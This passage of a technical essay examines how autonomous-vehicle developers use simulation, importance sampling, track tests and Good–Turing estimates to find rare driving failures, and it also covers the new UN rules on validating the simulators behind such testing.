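They propose three remedies. Developers can collect or generate more examples of rare events and train on them. They can build systems that generalize and reason better, which is Olson's argument about the 16-year-old. Or they can make dangerous events less common, for instance with rules that keep the car out of risky positions or roadside sensors that see around corners. Simulation mostly serves the first remedy, where the standard tool is a statistical method called importance sampling.

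### Oversampling danger and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes dangerous events far more common in the simulator than on the road, then gives each one less weight when estimating the crash rate.

Suppose a dangerous cut-in happens on one trip in 100,000. The car crashes in one of every ten cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is one per million trips. A developer who simulates ordinary traffic needs about 100 million trips to see 100 crashes, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10 percent.

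Now the developer puts a cut-in into half of all simulated trips. In 2,000 trips the car meets about 1,000 cut-ins and crashes about 100 times. That is one crash per 20 trips, which is obviously not the rate on the road. To correct it, the developer multiplies each crash by the natural frequency of the cut-in divided by its frequency in the test:

weight = (1/100,000) ÷ (1/2) = 0.00002

The 100 crashes then count as 0.002 of a crash. Dividing by 2,000 trips gives the correct rate of one crash per million trips, with about the same precision and one fifty-thousandth of the simulated driving.

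In general, if p(x) is the natural probability of scenario x, q(x) is its probability in the test, and c is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n tests is

crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of c(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

The method works only if q(x) is greater than zero for every scenario that can occur and can end in a crash. If the test leaves out a dangerous scenario, weighting the results cannot correct for the omission.

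Real traffic is harder than this example because every vehicle makes a choice at every moment. The weight for a whole drive is the product of the ratios for all the altered choices, and if the developer alters thousands of them, the weights vary so much that the estimate becomes useless. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested an entire driving system on a simulated highway this way and needed 2 to 20 times fewer simulations than with ordinary sampling, which is a useful reduction but a small one given how rare crashes are.

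Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, changed fewer than 2 percent of the maneuvers near the car. They left nearly all the simulated traffic alone because most crashes involve only one or two vehicles and a few seconds. At each moment, their program multiplied how likely a maneuver was by how likely it was to cause a crash. It then made a nearby vehicle's maneuver more probable if the score was above a threshold. For one of their two simulated cars, crashes rose to 0.046 per 400-meter test. After weighting, the crash rate matched the one from ordinary simulated traffic, but estimating it took about 23,000 tests instead of 141 million.

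In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns from the rewards, which here depended on crashes. Because almost no drive ends in a crash, ordinary reinforcement learning learned nothing in a comparison task. The "dense" version removed every time step without danger, 99.3 percent of the total in that task, and joined the rest. It learned to cause crashes, including one in which three vehicles boxed in the car being tested.

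In their basic highway test, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, and the number of tests needed fell from 190 million to 91,000. The team also drove a real Lincoln sedan on two test tracks, where its software reacted to virtual vehicles around it. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million on each without the method. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), an announcement from the University of Michigan test center involved in the work, reports a 99.99 percent reduction in test miles.

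### Why reweighting cannot add a missing danger

Feng and colleagues use "unbiased" to mean only that the accelerated test produces the same result, on average, as their model of natural traffic. The model's results may still differ from results on real roads.

In the worked example, suppose the road also has a danger that the traffic model lacks, such as gravel spilling from a truck. If this happens on one trip in 500,000 and the car crashes every time, the true crash rate rises to three per million trips, but the simulator's estimate stays at one per million. Running more simulated trips only narrows the margin of error around that wrong estimate.

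Simulated testing can also miss a danger that is in the model. If the gravel spills at its natural rate in the half of the trips that have no added cut-in, the chance of seeing even one spill in 2,000 trips is about 1 in 500. The formal condition holds, since q(x) is above zero, but the developer will almost certainly get the wrong answer without warning. The method saves effort only if the developer already has a fair idea of where the danger lies. In the 2021 study, that idea came from simplified stand-ins for the car being tested. Because the stand-ins could be wrong, the researchers kept part of the sampling at natural frequencies, which makes testing somewhat slower.

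Their traffic model shows how much a simulation can leave out. It was based on real drives in Michigan, all on highways at about 45 to 90 miles an hour, in daylight and on dry roads. A simulated vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration. It could brake at no more than 4 meters per second squared, roughly half of what a modern car can manage in an emergency on dry pavement. Simulated vehicles could therefore cut in at a bad moment, but they could not make a full emergency stop, drop a mattress on the road or drive the wrong way down the highway.

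The 2023 study added roundabouts and city streets, but it too covered mainly the shape of the road and the things moving on it, which are two of the six layers engineers use to describe a driving scene. The other four are signs and traffic rules, temporary changes such as construction zones, weather and light, and digital information. Feng and colleagues say they could extend the method to further layers by collecting data on a large scale. That is probably right, but each new kind of condition would require new data from the road or someone's existing recordings.

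Newer tools have the same limit. In *Evaluation as Evolution*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) steer simulated traffic toward collisions and penalize it for straying from what their model learned about real driving. They found 9 percent more failures than the best earlier method on one public dataset and up to 21 percent more on another, and training on those failures made the driving software more robust. The penalty keeps the scenes believable, but it also keeps the search close to traffic the model has already learned.

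Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes two of the tools used by the company, which supplies driving systems to carmakers. One searches millions of hours of driving for failures that recur, and the other generates variations of them in different light, weather and road layouts. Mobileye says the search tool deliberately ignores "black swan" events, combinations so unusual that they will hardly ever repeat. This is a sensible use of engineering time, because a recurring fault causes more harm than a unique one, but it leaves the cars to encounter those events in service.

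The answer for premise 4 depends on the kind of fault. Developers don't need hundreds of millions of road miles to learn how a car handles cut-ins, because a simulator can stage thousands of them. But they still need real-world experience to learn that a kind of danger exists. Koopman, Kane and Black noted that ordinary cars with human drivers can supply most of that experience.

### Work zones from other people's dashcams

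Ghosh and colleagues tested that last possibility with construction zones, which are familiar but rare in driving datasets. Their system, Dash2Sim, turns ordinary dashcam videos into scenes for a closed-loop simulator. They recovered 4,244 scenes from 17 US cities, about 35 hours of driving.

A single camera cannot tell a small object nearby from a large one far away, so the system first matches the video to Google Street View images with known locations to work out the scale of the scene and the car's path. It then finds the vehicles, cones, barrels and signs in the video, places them in three dimensions and adds a map from OpenStreetMap, which volunteers maintain.

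To check the scenes without inspecting each one, the researchers replayed the original driver's path in the simulator. They assumed the drivers had got through safely, so if a replay shows a collision or a departure from the road, the reconstruction or the map is probably wrong. They kept the 2,201 scenes in which the replayed path scored above 90 out of 100. This filter is sensible, but the scoring rules favor uneventful driving, so it can throw out correct scenes in which the driver had to brake hard or swerve. Replays of nuPlan's own set of difficult scenes, recorded by a properly equipped fleet, score only 85 on average.

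The planners had been trained on ordinary driving from nuPlan, and they did badly. Those that relied only on learning scored between 17.7 and 32.7, a planner built on hand-written rules scored 53.0, and one that combined the two scored 57.5. The scoring required the car to follow the channel marked by the cones. When any mapped lane was allowed, the best score rose to 68.8, still far below the score for the human drivers' replayed paths.

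Removing all moving traffic from the scenes helped only a little, so the difficulty lay in the layout. The planners tended to follow the mapped lane, but a work zone often requires a car to leave it. Adding training scenes from even one city improved the weakest planner's results across all 17 cities, and adding scenes from ten gave most of the possible improvement. This is encouraging for simulation because a modest amount of the right data also helps the planner in places it was not trained on.

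It is less clear whether the results apply to robotaxis. The test used research planners with perfect knowledge of every object, so it could not show whether a real system would recognize a half-hidden sign. The scenes come from daytime drives in good weather, have no working traffic lights, and were filmed with one forward-facing camera that missed most of the surroundings. Ghosh and colleagues call it an open problem whether the scores predict performance on the road. The results do show that other people's videos can be used to simulate a previously untested condition, in this case construction zones, and that planners can still find it hard.

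### When scores stop improving

Driving software can also score at the top of a simulated benchmark and still have serious faults. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading systems all score too high for it to distinguish between them. Sun and colleagues report that leading planners' scores on closed-loop benchmarks have approached or passed reported human levels. They attribute these scores to small sets of scenes, simulated drivers who always give way, and scoring that checks only a few kinds of event. NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, went from five scoring measures in its first version to nine in its second.

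Researchers tried a different kind of scoring on 151 difficult scenes from a public Waymo dataset. Without running a simulation, they showed people the path a planner had chosen alongside the path an expert driver took, and asked whether the planner's path added a danger. They then sorted the dangers into 32 types based on California's driver handbook, with AI agents helping to check the labels. One leading planner, Poutine, added at least one danger in 65 percent of the scenes, and another, RAP, did so in 51 percent. An older score, based on human ratings of sample paths, missed many of these dangers. Even among the paths it rated highest, 40 percent added a danger.

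The 65 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the annotators were told to mark every plausible threat, including risks that might arise later, and the list of dangers includes driving that is merely poor. Dangers in the collision category appeared in 17 percent of Poutine's scenes and 9 percent of RAP's. Those rates are still high for planners with excellent scores, even on scenes chosen for their difficulty.

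A plateau in benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that simulated testing is exhausted. The simulated scenes may still contain many failures that the scoring rules don't cover. If so, the developer needs a better way to score the drives before sending out more cars to look for unusual roads.

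## Checking a simulator against the road

Even a perfect scoring rule can only measure what happened in the simulator. The car may behave differently on the road, a difference engineers call the simulation gap. The gap can arise because simulated cameras and lidar produce slightly wrong readings, simulated brakes and tires respond differently from real ones, or simulated road users don't behave like real people. The driving software may also run faster or slower on the test computer than in the car.

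### False passes and false alarms

The gap between the simulator and the road can cause two kinds of error. A false pass is a scenario the car handles in the simulator but fails on the road, and a false alarm is one it fails in the simulator but would handle on the road.

If a simulator reports a fault that the car doesn't have, engineers waste time on it, and "fixing" it can make the car needlessly cautious. But engineers investigate failures, so they may notice that the simulator is wrong. They have much less reason to investigate a pass. False passes can also make simulated testing look exhausted too early, because more simulation reveals nothing new while road tests keep revealing faults. The developer may conclude that only more driving will help, when a more accurate simulator would have exposed the same faults.

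Developers can look for these errors by staging the same scenario on a test track, comparing the statistics of simulated and real traffic, or re-creating real crashes. Re-creating a crash is a good check on the physics, because if the simulated drivers steer and brake as the real ones did, the vehicles should collide at the same place and speed. It is a weaker check on the driving system, because once the software replaces one of the drivers, the simulated events no longer follow the recorded ones, and nobody knows what would really have happened.

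### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested one scenario both in simulation and on a test track in Concord, California. In the scenario, a car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The researchers built a detailed virtual copy of the track and simulated 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. They called a run unsafe if the center of the car came within 2.5 meters of the center of the pedestrian, which leaves about 40 centimeters in front of the bumper. About 2 percent of the simulated runs were unsafe.

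They then picked seven versions and ran them 23 times on the real track, using a Lincoln sedan, the open-source driving software Apollo and a dummy pulled by a motor.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (2 versions, 8 runs) | 5 | 3 |
| Safe (5 versions, 15 runs) | 1 | 14 |

The simulator was useful for finding dangerous scenarios. Five of the eight runs it had marked as dangerous were also dangerous in physical tests, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second before that collision, a fault that a test of the planner alone would have missed.

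The single false pass is harder to interpret. One in 15 is about 7 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 32 percent. If 7 percent of the simulator's roughly 1,270 passes were false, there would be about 85 false passes, compared with about 26 failures that it flagged. This estimate is probably too high, because the researchers had chosen three of the five passing versions for being close to failure, and the false pass was one of those three. Still, when nearly every test ends in a pass, even a small share of false passes can outnumber all the failures found.

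In the version with the false pass, the simulated car stayed 5.85 meters from the pedestrian. On the track, the distances in three runs were 1.94, 6.36 and 5.73 meters. The simulator was about right for two runs and badly wrong for the other. Another version produced distances from 3.4 to 14.4 meters in five runs. A single simulated pass is weak evidence about a car whose behavior varies this much, so the developer needs to estimate how often the car passes.

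Some of the variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand at the end of a countdown. To allow for this, Fremont and colleagues fed the timings from the track back into the simulator, and repeated four of the tests five times each. They compared paths using a measure that gives a score of 1 when two paths stay a meter apart throughout. The simulated paths scored 0.9 to 1.4 against the real ones, but only 0.2 to 0.4 against each other. A stricter measure, based on the worst moment, gave differences of about 5 to 11 meters or seconds. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not properly model a slight uphill slope. The researchers concluded that they could use their simulator to pick good tests for the track, but not to support guarantees about the real car.

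Track tests are also a very slow way to certify a good simulator, though they can expose a bad one fairly quickly. Eight people needed half a day to set up this scenario, with one pedestrian at one corner, and another half day for about 25 runs. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 simulated passes are false, a team would need about 3,000 independent track runs without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. At 25 runs a day, that would take 120 days for this scenario alone.

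### Matching the statistics of real traffic

Comparing statistics costs less because it requires no staged tests. A University of Michigan group used this method in a two-part assessment published in October 2026. The group generated traffic with TeraSim, an open-source simulator introduced in *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Its road users imitate recorded traffic and react to the car being tested.

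Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added human error to the simulator because recorded traffic contains so few crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* explains that at every time step, each simulated vehicle has a small probability of temporarily ignoring one of its six nearest neighbors. These lapses can lead to unscripted dangerous cut-ins, red-light running or roundabout conflicts.

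The researchers then adjusted the error probabilities until the simulated crashes resembled real ones. If A(k,i) is the contribution of error i to crash type k, and I(i) is the factor by which they scale the probability of that error, the simulated frequency of crash type k is approximately

R(k) = the sum over i of A(k,i) × I(i)

They chose the factors that brought these frequencies closest to the real ones, without letting any probability more than double or fall by more than half in a round. The formula holds only for small changes, so they then reran the simulation and repeated the adjustment.

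*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulated traffic, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records for 2016 to 2021. The mix of crash types is also close to Ann Arbor's. But the researchers had tuned the simulator to match real crashes, so the close match mainly shows that the tuning worked. A stronger test would use something they had not tuned, such as near misses, which are also far more common than crashes, but their comparison doesn't include these. They also had no real data to compare with the simulated traffic's density, speed or waiting times at lights.

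They mainly assessed Autoware.Universe, open-source driving software that they acknowledge may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. They first tested it on 14 driving skills, with 33 to 99 cases for each. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Autoware passed 6 of the 14, including following another car, responding to a car cutting in and stopping for traffic lights. It hit pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk in 79 percent of runs, and collided in 71 percent of runs when an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also failed the unprotected left turn, though it collided in less than 3 percent of those runs.

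Next, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a virtual copy of the Mcity test track, in traffic that oversampled dangerous behavior. After reweighting, its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Sun and colleagues had put the ratio at about 2,000 in 2025. More than half of the apparent improvement comes from raising the human benchmark from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles.

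The laps also exposed faults that nobody had written a test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck when another vehicle edged in at a particular position relative to it. The researchers reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it. In other laps, Autoware stopped in the middle of an intersection for a car facing a red light, because its predictions of other vehicles' movements did not account for traffic lights. A simulator can therefore reveal failures its makers did not plan for, at least when they arise from ordinary traffic.

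These simulated results include no perception errors, because the researchers gave Autoware the correct position of every object. Autoware could well crash more often with real cameras and lidar.

The researchers also tested two real cars at Mcity. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 passed all ten of its cases, five with a dummy car turning left across its path and five with a dummy child crossing the road. These results don't measure the simulation gap, because the researchers reported no simulated runs of Tesla's software for comparison.

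The other car was a Lincoln running Autoware. It drove on an otherwise empty track while its software reacted to virtual traffic. It had a variety of crashes, which Liu and colleagues describe as consistent with the simulation, but they give no crash rate for the track. The same traffic model controlled the other vehicles in both settings, and the software again received the correct position of every object. The comparison therefore tests how the real car steers and brakes, but it can't reveal errors in simulated sensors or simulated human behavior, which Liu and colleagues name as the main sources of the gap between simulation and reality.

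### Waabi's 99.7 percent

Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, argues that matching overall statistics is not enough. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025) gives the example of a truck that brakes hard equally often in simulation and on the road. In the simulator it might be braking for pedestrians who aren't there, and on the highway for scraps of tire. An engineer who used the simulator to find the cause of the hard braking on the highway would then look in the wrong place.

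Waabi instead compares individual drives. It records a real drive and builds a virtual copy of the scene, including the other vehicles, the weather and the light. The same version of the driving software then drives through the copy, with simulated sensor readings, for what is typically tens of seconds. Waabi compares the truck's two paths using the formula

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

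In March 2025 Waabi announced a score of 99.7 percent, which it still gives as the average. This kind of test covers the part of the gap between simulation and road that the Michigan assessment left out, because the software has to interpret simulated sensor readings. If the simulated camera made a parked truck hard to see, the path driven in simulation would probably differ from the one driven on the road.

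The score is less informative than it looks because Urtasun doesn't say what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance traveled, a truck going 60 miles an hour would be off by about 1.6 meters after 20 seconds, which is 0.3 percent of the roughly 540 meters it covers. A truck in a standard US freeway lane has about half a meter to spare on each side. With a different denominator, the error could be much smaller.

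An average can also hide the cases that matter most. If 997 of 1,000 scenes matched perfectly and the other three scored zero, the average would still be 99.7 percent. Waabi's announcement does not give the number of scenes or the spread of scores. Its five examples, which scored from 99.0 to 99.8, are all lane changes and merges. A more useful safety measure would be how often the truck passed in simulation but failed in the matching real drive, especially in scenes where it nearly crashed.

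Urtasun calls the score "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving. She told Tech Brew (2025) that a match across very many situations would prove "there's no difference between the real world and simulation". Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports Waabi's claim that simulation can now prove its driverless trucks safe without running them for miles on real roads. The published examples support the narrower conclusion that the simulator closely reproduces some routine highway driving.

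Waabi also drives a real truck on a real road while the truck's software reacts to simulated traffic. This lets the company test a dangerous cut-in with real brakes and steering, without endangering anyone. The other vehicle is still simulated, so any error in how it looks or behaves would carry over into the test.

### What the UN rules ask for

Regulators have to decide how far to trust a manufacturer's simulator. On June 24, 2026, the United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating the vehicles.

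Under these rules, a manufacturer that relies on simulation must show that its simulator is credible. *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists a June amendment requiring manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the set of programs that together produce a simulated test) and identify its limitations. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, read the earlier draft as also requiring manufacturers to estimate numerical error and explain any discrepancies between simulated and real results.

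London works for rFpro, which sells simulators and would benefit from strict requirements. But he also notes that the draft only expects quality to be proportionate to the risk and sets no minimum accuracy, so it requires no figure like Waabi's 99.7 percent. He suspects the draft omits a minimum because accuracy depends on how each user sets up a simulator, which makes products very difficult to compare.

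The rules don't rely on simulation alone. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the credibility requirements apply to track and road tests too. The manufacturer must also have a safety management system that auditors can inspect, and must report safety-related occurrences once its vehicles are in service. It presents its evidence in a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market.

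Combining these methods makes sense because they miss different things. Simulation can cover thousands of variations, including ones too dangerous to stage, but it may produce false passes. A track test uses real sensors and brakes, though the Concord team managed only about 25 runs in a day. Driving on public roads adds unplanned situations, but few of them are dangerous. An audit can examine how the company chose its scenarios and what it did about surprising results. In-service reports can reveal a false pass that the other methods missed, but only after the car has failed on a public road.

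An authority can run its own confirmatory tests, which may be virtual. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in April to explain that such tests should stay within the scope and capability of the toolchain. This limit is sensible, but it protects only against known weaknesses, because a manufacturer can't document a limitation it doesn't know about.

By early December 2026, the rules were approved but not yet in force as a binding UN regulation. They exist in two versions under two international agreements. One is the 1958 agreement, whose parties recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The UN sent those parties the draft, numbered 185, on July 30 (United Nations, 2026). It will be adopted and take effect on the same day unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official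 who expects adoption in January 2027.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the other version, under a 1998 agreement, entered that agreement's global registry on the day of the vote, and the United States and China were among those in favor. It does not apply automatically inside any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for incorporating the rules, but can decline if it explains why in writing. The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement, so the vote alone did not require Waymo to prove its simulator's credibility to US regulators.

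### Validating a simulator in the long tail

The methods described so far all compare simulation with real events. Critics can reply that developers lack such events in the long tail, as with the tornado in Waymo's demonstrations. A simulator that is excellent wherever anyone can check it could therefore still be wrong in the rare situations for which developers need it most.

The experiments give this objection some support. Fremont and colleagues copied every bump and crack of a road surface, and their simulator still missed a near collision at an ordinary corner. The Michigan group tuned its traffic to common types of crash in one state, and Waabi's published examples are routine maneuvers. None of these results shows how accurate a simulator is in unusual conditions, and there is little reason to assume the gap is smaller there.

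Defenders of simulation answer that a simulator accurate in familiar situations can also be accurate in new ones, partly because the physics doesn't change. Fog scatters light the same way whether or not there is an elephant in the road, so a developer can check the parts of a simulator separately and then combine them in new scenes. London reports that rFpro has validated its lighting, fog and cloud models against theory, and its camera model against both theory and experimental data. This is a vendor's account of its own product, but checking components is a sound method and doesn't require a recording of every combination.

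It works less well when the parts affect one another in ways the model leaves out, as may have happened with the slight slope at Concord. Physics also helps little with human behavior. It can predict how far a car slides on a flooded street, but not whether the driver behind will stop, turn around or try to squeeze past.

The case also depends on the idea behind the Waymo World Model, that training on a huge range of videos carries over to rare events. Waymo's announcement included no measurements to support this. Sun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that generative driving models often got vehicle physics and road users' behavior wrong, and that these errors became more common as simulations ran longer. The driving models they cited dated from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may well do better. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reported that some experts still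 doubt that AI-generated data reflects reality closely enough.

Developers could test a simulator by leaving every recording of some rare condition, such as standing water, out of its training data and using it to predict how often the car will fail in that condition. They could then flood part of a test track and compare the prediction with the car's actual failure rate. If the predictions held up across many such conditions, developers would have good reason to trust the simulator on the next condition missing from its training data.

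Test tracks also narrow the objection, because once somebody has thought of a rare condition, developers can often stage it instead of waiting to meet it on the road. A mattress in a freeway lane or a dog on a cable leash would be fairly easy to set up. Among the conditions that people can name, the objection is strongest for those they can't safely stage or easily record, such as a tornado or a crowd fleeing a fire.

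## Deciding when simulation is exhausted and estimating what is still unseen

A developer's simulated tests eventually stop revealing new faults. According to the common argument, the developer must then wait a long time to encounter the rest on the road. The length of that wait depends on how much remains unseen, which a developer can estimate from its own driving logs.

### Two discovery rates

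A developer can detect when simulation is exhausted by comparing the number of new kinds of failure found per simulated mile with the number found per road mile. If only the simulated rate falls toward zero, simulated testing is exhausted. If both rates fall toward zero, the car has few faults left that anyone is likely to encounter soon. If neither rate does, the simulator is still worth running.

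Simulators often oversample dangerous situations, so the trend in each rate matters more than its level. The software also has to stay the same during the count, because any update can introduce new faults.

Testers cannot tell from simulation alone that it is exhausted. If the last 100 million simulated miles exposed nothing new, the car may have no faults left to find, but the results would look the same if the scenes lacked whatever would make it fail, the scoring rules missed the failure, or the simulator produced false passes. Koopman's *Coverage Driven Metrics (Metrics Episode 5)* (2020) describes a test car that had trouble judging the distance to kangaroos in Australia because its software assumed that an animal's feet are on the ground. More simulated miles would not have exposed that fault unless they included kangaroos.

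A better search method doesn't solve this. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, describe a program that predicts where a driving system will fail, tests it there, and corrects its predictions as results come in. The researchers guarantee that the program will eventually cover all failure states, but only those the tester defined, so a person still has to include hazards such as a kangaroo on the road.

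The developer therefore has to look at road failures too. For each new kind of failure, engineers can try to reproduce it in the simulator as it was the day before the failure happened. If they only need to choose different settings, they could have found the fault in simulation but hadn't run the right test. If they have to add an object, a behavior or a scoring rule, they could not have found it there, which is evidence that simulation was exhausted. Adding the missing piece ends the exhaustion for a while, because engineers can then combine a new object, such as a kangaroo, with every road, speed and kind of light already in the simulator.

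Waymo publishes neither rate. It says that driverless miles reveal novel situations, which implies that its road rate is above zero but doesn't show that its simulated rate has fallen. Simulation was not exhausted for the open-source software Autoware, because the Michigan group's simulated laps were still exposing faults that nobody had written a test for.

Koopman recommends tracking how often surprises occur, with separate counts for perception (such as telling whether a yellow blob is a person or a loose tarp) and planning. He warns that a million miles without a surprise would show only that looking for more has become expensive. Many edge cases could remain, and a developer needs a way to estimate how often its cars will encounter them.

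### The Good–Turing estimate

The unseen share is the probability that the next situation on the road is of a kind not met before. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published a simple method for estimating this kind of probability, building on an idea of Alan Turing's.

1. Take a log of n events and sort them into kinds.
2. Remove one event at random and check whether its kind appears anywhere else in the log.
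3. It appears nowhere else only if that kind occurs exactly once. If f₁ kinds occur exactly once, the chance of this is f₁/n.
4. If events arrive independently and the road doesn't change, the removed event is a fair stand-in for the next one.

So the chance that the next event is of a new kind is roughly

unseen share ≈ f₁/n

Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 events, and 300 kinds of event appear exactly once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 300/10,000, or 3 percent. If the cars log one event every 100 miles, they will encounter a new kind about every 3,300 miles.

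Algebra confirms the shortcut. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n events with probability n × p × (1−p)^(n−1). Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1−p)^(n−1), which is the expected unseen share after n−1 events, so the formula is off by only one event.

The estimate is accurate enough when the unseen share is a few percent. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its mean squared error is at most about 0.618/n for n events, however the kinds of event are distributed. With 10,000 events, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points. But this bound does little to help a developer distinguish an unseen share of 0.01 percent from one of 0.001 percent. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can reliably keep the ratio of the estimate to the true share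 close to 1 for every possible distribution. To estimate very small shares, the developer has to assume something about the shape of the distribution's tail, which is itself in dispute.

Real events don't arrive independently either. Koopman, Kane and Black list some that affect many cars at once, such as floods, clock changes and Halloween costumes. A log that runs from January to September contains no Halloween, and the developer can't detect that gap from f₁/n. The estimate also applies only to the places in the log. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon drive without a person behind the wheel in Denver, and an unseen share calculated in Phoenix would be a poor guide to a Denver winter.

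### What counts as a kind

The result also depends on how narrow the categories of events are. A pedestrian in a T. rex costume may still be unseen if it has its own category, but not if it counts as "pedestrian in the road", which the cars met long ago.

Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), a group that includes two Audi engineers, used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from German highways into 64, 128 or 253 kinds. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, they calculated how many scenes a developer would need to be 95 percent sure of having seen every kind, plus a hypothetical extra kind that makes up one scene in 1,000.

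| Kinds | Scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 |
| 128 | 29,986 |
| 253 | 35,773 |

The training set had 9,841 scenes, enough to count as complete with 64 kinds but far too few with 128. The jump probably occurred because at least one of the finer kinds contained only about one scene. When the hypothetical kind was much rarer, at one scene in 100,000, the developer needed about 300,000 scenes regardless of the number of kinds, because finding that kind took longer than finding all the others. The researchers call these figures approximate and say they have no reliable way to choose the right number of kinds.

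A developer can make its data look complete by using broad categories. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) reports 100 percent coverage under certain conditions in an experiment that grouped more than 200,000 scenarios from the same highway recordings into just 10 categories. The paper leaves the completeness of the underlying data to future research. Neither experiment could have detected an object such as a mattress on the highway. Roßberg and colleagues' scenes contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, and their network assigns every scene to the nearest existing kind.

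Very fine categories have the opposite effect. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the Good–Turing idea to count kinds that appear fewer than a minimum number of times, since one example may not be enough to learn from. When they split 14 activities recorded by body-worn motion sensors into 44 and then 78 kinds, by the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of movement, the poorly covered share rose. With a still finer split, about 95 percent of the data belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. They got the same 95 percent from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that this is a general property of machine learning in use. The match is weak evidence for that, because almost any dataset looks mostly unseen if it is split finely enough, and a dataset as small as 275 admissions needs less splitting.

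For a driving developer, the most useful rule is probably to treat two events as the same kind if one fix would solve both. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a similar approach at Mobileye. When the driving software fails, an AI agent called Meteor proposes a name for the problem, such as pedestrians whose legs are hidden, and searches for more examples. It accepts the kind only if the software does significantly worse on those examples than on average. This bases the count on actual faults, but the kinds change whenever the software does, and two companies' counts can't be compared.

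### How the shape of the tail decides the argument

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) presented a version of the long-tail argument using two imaginary cars. Each car meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles. The first car has 100 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 million miles. Testing reveals each of them about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. The second car has 100,000 possible surprises, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. Testing reveals only 1 percent of them. After the developer fixes those, the car still meets a surprise every 1.01 million miles.

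The two cars start with the same failure rate, so failures per mile can't distinguish them, but the Good–Turing estimate can. Each car meets about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles. Almost none of the first car's surprises appear only once, so its estimated unseen share is close to zero. About 990 of the second car's surprises appear only once, so its estimated unseen share is 99 percent. The difference would already be obvious after 100 million miles, when the estimates would be about 37 percent for the first car and more than 99 percent for the second.

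Real tails presumably contain a mixture of common and rare kinds. A standard way to describe one is a power law, in which the frequency of a kind is proportional to its rank raised to a negative power:

frequency of the kind at rank r ∝ r^(−β)

The smaller β is, the heavier the tail. After n events, a developer has typically met the kinds whose probability is above about 1/n, which are those down to rank n^(1/β). The probabilities of all the kinds beyond a given rank add up to something proportional to that rank raised to the power 1−β. Combining the two gives

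unseen share ∝ n^(−(β−1)/β)

If β is 1.25, the exponent is −0.2, so ten times as much driving multiplies the unseen share by 10^(−0.2), or 0.63. A developer that starts with an unseen share of 3 percent would still have 1.9 percent after ten times the driving and 1.2 percent after a hundred times.

| How frequency falls | Cut in unseen share from ten times the driving | Driving needed to cut it tenfold |
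|---|---|---|
| Rank to the power −1.25 | 37 percent | 100,000 times as much |
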